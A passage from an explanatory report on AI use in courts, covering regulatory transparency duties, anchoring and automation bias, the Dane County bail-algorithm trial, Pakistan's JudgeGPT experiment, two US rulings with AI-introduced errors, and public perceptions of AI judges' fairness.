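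| **England and Wales**, judicial policy in effect | No general duty to describe preparatory work | The judiciary must approve it, and government bodies record their own tools publicly | Yes, through pilots overseen by a group that a judge chairs | General promise of transparency | Internal escalation, ordinary appeal |
| **India**, draft | Yes, if it materially assists and may affect the proceedings | Yes, in the court's register | Yes, at least yearly, in-house | Yearly summary | Application to the court for prohibited uses, suspension of the tool |
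| **US Rule 707**, stalled | No, it covers parties' evidence | No | The party shows reliability and the judge decides | No separate duty to publish | The judge excludes the evidence |
| **Brazil**, in force | Optional in a ruling drafted with generative AI, but the court logs the use | Yes, on Sinapses | Yes, courts under national oversight | Partly | Correction or withdrawal of the tool |
| **UNESCO**, advice | Recommends transparency | No binding duty | Recommends auditability | No binding duty | None |

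None of these duties requires routine audits by an independent outsider as a condition of using a tool in court. The EU comes closest to outside scrutiny, since regulators can demand documents and tests, but the supplier does the first check. India would require the most regular audits, but they would also be the least open.

None of them requires anyone to publish annotation guidelines either. The EU's technical documentation must describe how people labelled the data, and India's assessments would cover the training data's source and quality, but both kinds of record go mainly to officials. Under either system, a litigant could learn that a court used a classifier and still not know whose reading of the law it was trained on.

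The EU database and India's register could fix much of this by linking each tool's entry to its annotation guidelines and latest audit report, with confidential details removed. This would be a small addition, since they already have, or would have, an entry for each tool. India would also have to change its in-house rule before an independent team could write the audit report. Litigants would still need notice that the court had used a tool in their case, early enough to object before the judge decides.

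## Is a human judge's final say enough?

Most of these rules rely on a human judge to make the final decision. This protects litigants only if judges can still reach a different result after seeing the tool's output. Courts also need people to accept their rulings, and a judge's signature may or may not reassure them.

### How a tool could sway a judge

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or suggestion one sees, even after deciding that it is wrong. Suppose a judge would have imposed a 24-month sentence without an AI tool. The tool's suggestion is 36 months, which the judge considers too harsh, so the judge settles on 30. The judge has overruled the tool, but the defendant still serves six extra months because of it. An auditor who only counted how often judges adopt the tool's figure would record this case as a sign of independence.

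Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It may lead a judge to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it. Overlooking a problem is probably the greater danger with text. If a draft judgment leaves out a witness who supported the losing side, nothing in the draft prompts the judge to look for that witness.

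Outside influences can sway judges even without software. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* reports that anchoring and framing affected decisions in a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges. *Man and machine* cites a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A tool's advice may therefore simply compete with a prosecutor's.

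### The Dane County bail trial

The strongest evidence on how advice affects judges' decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple formula that does not read text. The PSA scores a person's risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, using their age, current charge and criminal history. It also adds a flag for violent crime. A second formula combines the scores with local policy and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no payment.

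Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the trial worked:

1. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Prosecutors could not influence the numbers.
2. Staff calculated the PSA for every case.
3. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. If it ended in an odd digit, the judge got no printout.
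4. The judge decided as usual, with a police account of the arrest and anything the lawyers added, and was free to ignore the recommendation.

Staff calculated the recommendation even when the judge never saw it, so the researchers could measure how often the two would have agreed anyway. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed an early batch of 1,891 cases. Their counts give these percentages:

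| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the printout and three-quarters with it, so most of the agreement is not evidence of deference. The printout moved about one decision in 18 towards the recommendation. Some of these decisions became harsher and others more lenient, so the overall share of people given cash bail hardly changed.

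The final results confirm that the tool had a modest influence. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the others affected had to post $500 or less. But the printout had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without.

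Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would respond to it. If the PSA was a poor guide, its small influence is only partly reassuring, because decisions still shifted in response to scores that carried little information, and more people with high scores had to find money for bail without any measurable gain in safety.

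The judge's freedom to disagree with the tool did protect some people. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that automatically following the PSA would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They estimate the same for Llama 3, an older language model, which they gave the same facts about each person. These estimates use the early data, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method.

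Results from one county may not apply elsewhere. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence in the early data that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, although the PSA does not use sex. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how a trial's measured effect depends on how readily its judges respond to advice. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to compare judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone.

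### When judges overrule a score

*Man and machine*, a review, also concludes that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In one laboratory study it covers, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence on judges declined over time.

However, overruling a tool can make decisions worse. When the Virginia judges departed from the recommendations, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, which may reflect bias. A study of 62 judges elsewhere found that some predicted misconduct better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved violence or other aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though an address was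 a poor predictor of risk. Whether a right to overrule the tool helps or hurts defendants therefore depends on the judge.

These findings may not carry over to language tools. A judge can ignore a score and decide from the file without extra work. But a judge may read a summary instead of the file, and a draft supplies reasons the judge would otherwise have to work out. To reject either for a good reason, the judge has to go back to the evidence.

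### A chatbot for judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment with a language tool for working judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Before it answers, it searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, and its footnotes link to the passages it retrieved. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups:

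- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a course of six lectures on how to use it and check its answers.
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course but did not get JudgeGPT.

Training greatly increased use. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course sent about 212 more prompts each than the control group, while those who had access but only general training sent about 25 more.

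The researchers also had a model classify what the judges asked for. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges sought information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked JudgeGPT to write or edit text for a decision they had apparently already made. In another fifth, they handed over more of the judging by asking for the right decision, the reasoning, or a ruling with little input from them. The targeted training seems to have encouraged judges to decide first and then ask for help with the wording.

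These figures show that some judges ask a chatbot to do the central part of their work, even in a programme that stressed their responsibility, but not how often the judges adopted the answers. A judge might ask for a decision to compare it with a view they have already formed, although the chatbot's answer could still influence the final wording or result.

Districts with more judges in the first group trained resolved more cases. A district with the median share, about 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than one with none, or 6.3% of the average. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise. If the fifth of judges with the tool produced the whole gain, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases. That is a large increase given that trained judges sent the chatbot only about five prompts a week. The researchers randomised judges, not districts, and had only one year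 of court records after the rollout, so other differences between districts may explain part of the gain.

Written rulings showed no sign of getting worse. An LLM compared rulings that judges wrote before and after the training. It preferred the later ones about 59% of the time for judges who had JudgeGPT and the targeted course, compared with 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and their combined assessment matched the LLM's choice 70.6% of the time, close to the 73.0% rate at which the lawyers agreed with each other. But the judges had submitted these rulings as part of their courses, so the rulings may not be typical, and a better-written ruling can still contain a wrong fact.

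Mehmood and colleagues could not yet measure how many rulings higher courts reversed. They also did not plant errors in JudgeGPT's answers, so the trial cannot show how many mistakes judges would catch, which is the most important gap in the evidence on judges' independence from language tools.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI-written summaries, with AI highlighting in the text, or without AI. The researchers found that AI can make such work more efficient. Highlighting may suit courts better than summaries because it keeps the full text in front of the reader, but a judge could still skip an important passage that the software didn't highlight.

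### Two orders that judges signed

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders containing errors that came from AI tools. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties, misquoted the law and referred to four individuals who did not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's ruling in a securities lawsuit contained misattributed quotations, MeriTalk reports.

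Both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. In October they told Senator Charles Grassley, the committee chair, what had happened. Wingate's law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity in preparing the order. A law school intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. Neither ruling had gone through the usual review before release, TribLive reports. The Washington Times (2025) notes that both judges had signed the final versions.

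A human therefore had the final say in both cases, but this did not stop the errors. Neals could hardly guard against automation bias without knowing that anyone had used a chatbot. The parties found these mistakes because they knew who was in the case and what they had said. They would have had more trouble spotting a draft that used real facts but gave too little weight to one side's best argument.

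Two cases cannot show how often this happens, and law clerks make mistakes without AI too. Both judges said they had tightened their review procedures, and Neals adopted a written AI policy. Better review should catch invented names and quotations. It will do less to prevent anchoring if the reviewer also starts from the AI-assisted draft.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), the survey of federal judges described earlier, found that about 62% of respondents had used AI in their work, so many chambers could face this problem. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. Judges and their staff used the tools most often for legal research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026).

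One in three judges surveyed allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI, 20% formally banned it and nearly 18% discouraged it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Judges can report only the use they know about, so the survey would have missed AI use like that of the intern in New Jersey. Use in chambers may therefore be higher than the judges reported.

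### Do people think AI courts are fair?

Researchers have studied public acceptance mainly by asking people to read about imaginary cases. Much of this work builds on *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), which reports two experiments. The scenarios varied in whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether the person affected got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to understand.

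Participants rated the algorithm's process as less fair than a human judge's, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap. Giving people a hearing before the AI judge and making its decisions easier to interpret each reduced the gap, according to a summary published by the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA, 2024). In some circumstances, people thought the AI judge was no less fair than the human one. The US National Center for State Courts (2023) suggests that the hearing may have helped more than the clearer reasoning.

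The result suggests that some people might prefer a machine that offers a hearing to a human who decides without one, which is a realistic choice in a crowded court. It does not mean that people are indifferent between a human and a machine when both offer a full hearing, because a hearing and clear reasons also make human judges seem fairer. A machine that lets people speak also may not give proper weight to what they say.

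The same three researchers and two colleagues later tested whether a human reviewer closes the gap. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who saw the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. The researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief, according to an outline of the work from the Tinbergen Institute (2025).

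Adding the human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap among white and conservative participants, even when the review was minimal, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token human check makes a seriously flawed automated process look legitimate.

Court policies that rely on a human's final say have a serious problem if people are as satisfied with a quick glance as with a careful review, because courts will then face no public pressure to choose the careful one. A court trying to clear its backlog could cut the time judges spend on each recommendation without losing public approval. The pressure would have to come from rules on review time or an audit of what judges actually check.

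The degree of human involvement seems to matter more in some other settings. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, which concerns public decisions outside the courts, participants rated procedures with high human involvement as the fairest and full automation as the least fair. Henning and Langenbach (2026) found in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. This is encouraging if the reasons are accurate, but people may be just as satisfied with a plausible explanation from an LLM that doesn't reflect how the model reached its output.

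### Why acceptance does not settle legitimacy

These experiments measure whether people believe in a court's authority (sociological legitimacy), not whether that authority is rightful (normative legitimacy). Flórez Rojas similarly distinguishes trust, people's willingness to depend on an institution, from trustworthiness, whether the institution deserves it. The human-washing result shows how trust and trustworthiness can differ, since brief review earned as much approval as thorough review.

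Public acceptance also cannot give a court powers it lacks under the law. If a constitution requires a human judge, a poll in favour of robot judges is a reason to consider changing the constitution, but courts must follow it until it is changed. Courts also have to protect unpopular people. Most of the public might be happy for software to sentence people convicted of sexual offences, but that would be very little evidence that the defendants were getting a fair trial.

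The philosopher John Danaher, whose work Flórez Rojas builds on, worries that algorithms could leave people with too little chance to take part in public decisions and contest them. On this view, a process that shuts people out is defective even if they are content with it. A writer in The Nation (2026) makes a related objection, that robot judges "are not deliberating; they're just computing". Someone who thinks courts exist mainly to produce correct and consistent results will find both arguments less persuasive. An opinion survey cannot settle which view of courts is right.

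Public rejection of an AI tool does not settle whether a court that uses it has legitimate authority. People may dislike the tool because it is unfamiliar, or because they compare it with an attentive human judge they would never get. A century ago, many people would have objected to a woman on the bench, but that would not have made her rulings illegitimate. If a tool helps a court decide correctly and on time, and litigants can challenge its output, public unease alone is a weak reason to call the court's authority unjustified.

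Unease is still worth investigating because people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair. A court that ignores public opinion may find its rulings harder to enforce. Objections can also reveal a real defect. Black liberals in the 2026 experiments may have still doubted the algorithm despite the human review, or they may have had less confidence in the reviewer. The published averages do not show which is true, so a court would need to ask people before deciding how to respond.

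### What real litigants think

The people in these experiments had nothing at stake. They did not spend months waiting for a hearing, pay a lawyer or lose custody of a child. The researchers also told them exactly how the court had used the algorithm. A real litigant may never find out, or may find out only after losing, and could then feel betrayed. Ratings of an imaginary process cannot show how strong that reaction would be.

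The field trials do not show how people feel about the use of AI in their cases. In Dane County, arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation. This kept the comparison clean but meant the trial could not measure how they felt about the tool. In Pakistan, the researchers surveyed judges about JudgeGPT and counted appeals, but counts of appeals are a poor substitute for litigants' opinions. Someone may accept an unfair ruling because an appeal costs too much, or appeal against a fair one to gain time. Sargeant found that no one in the UK has studied how AI-assisted processes affect the people whose cases go through them.

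Researchers still need to study people with real cases, including those who lost, to learn whether they knew about the tool, felt able to correct its output, and complied with the ruling. Researchers would also need to compare them with litigants in similar cases that judges decided without AI. People who cannot read the court's language, or who have no lawyer, deserve particular attention because they may gain the most from these tools and have the least chance of noticing an error.
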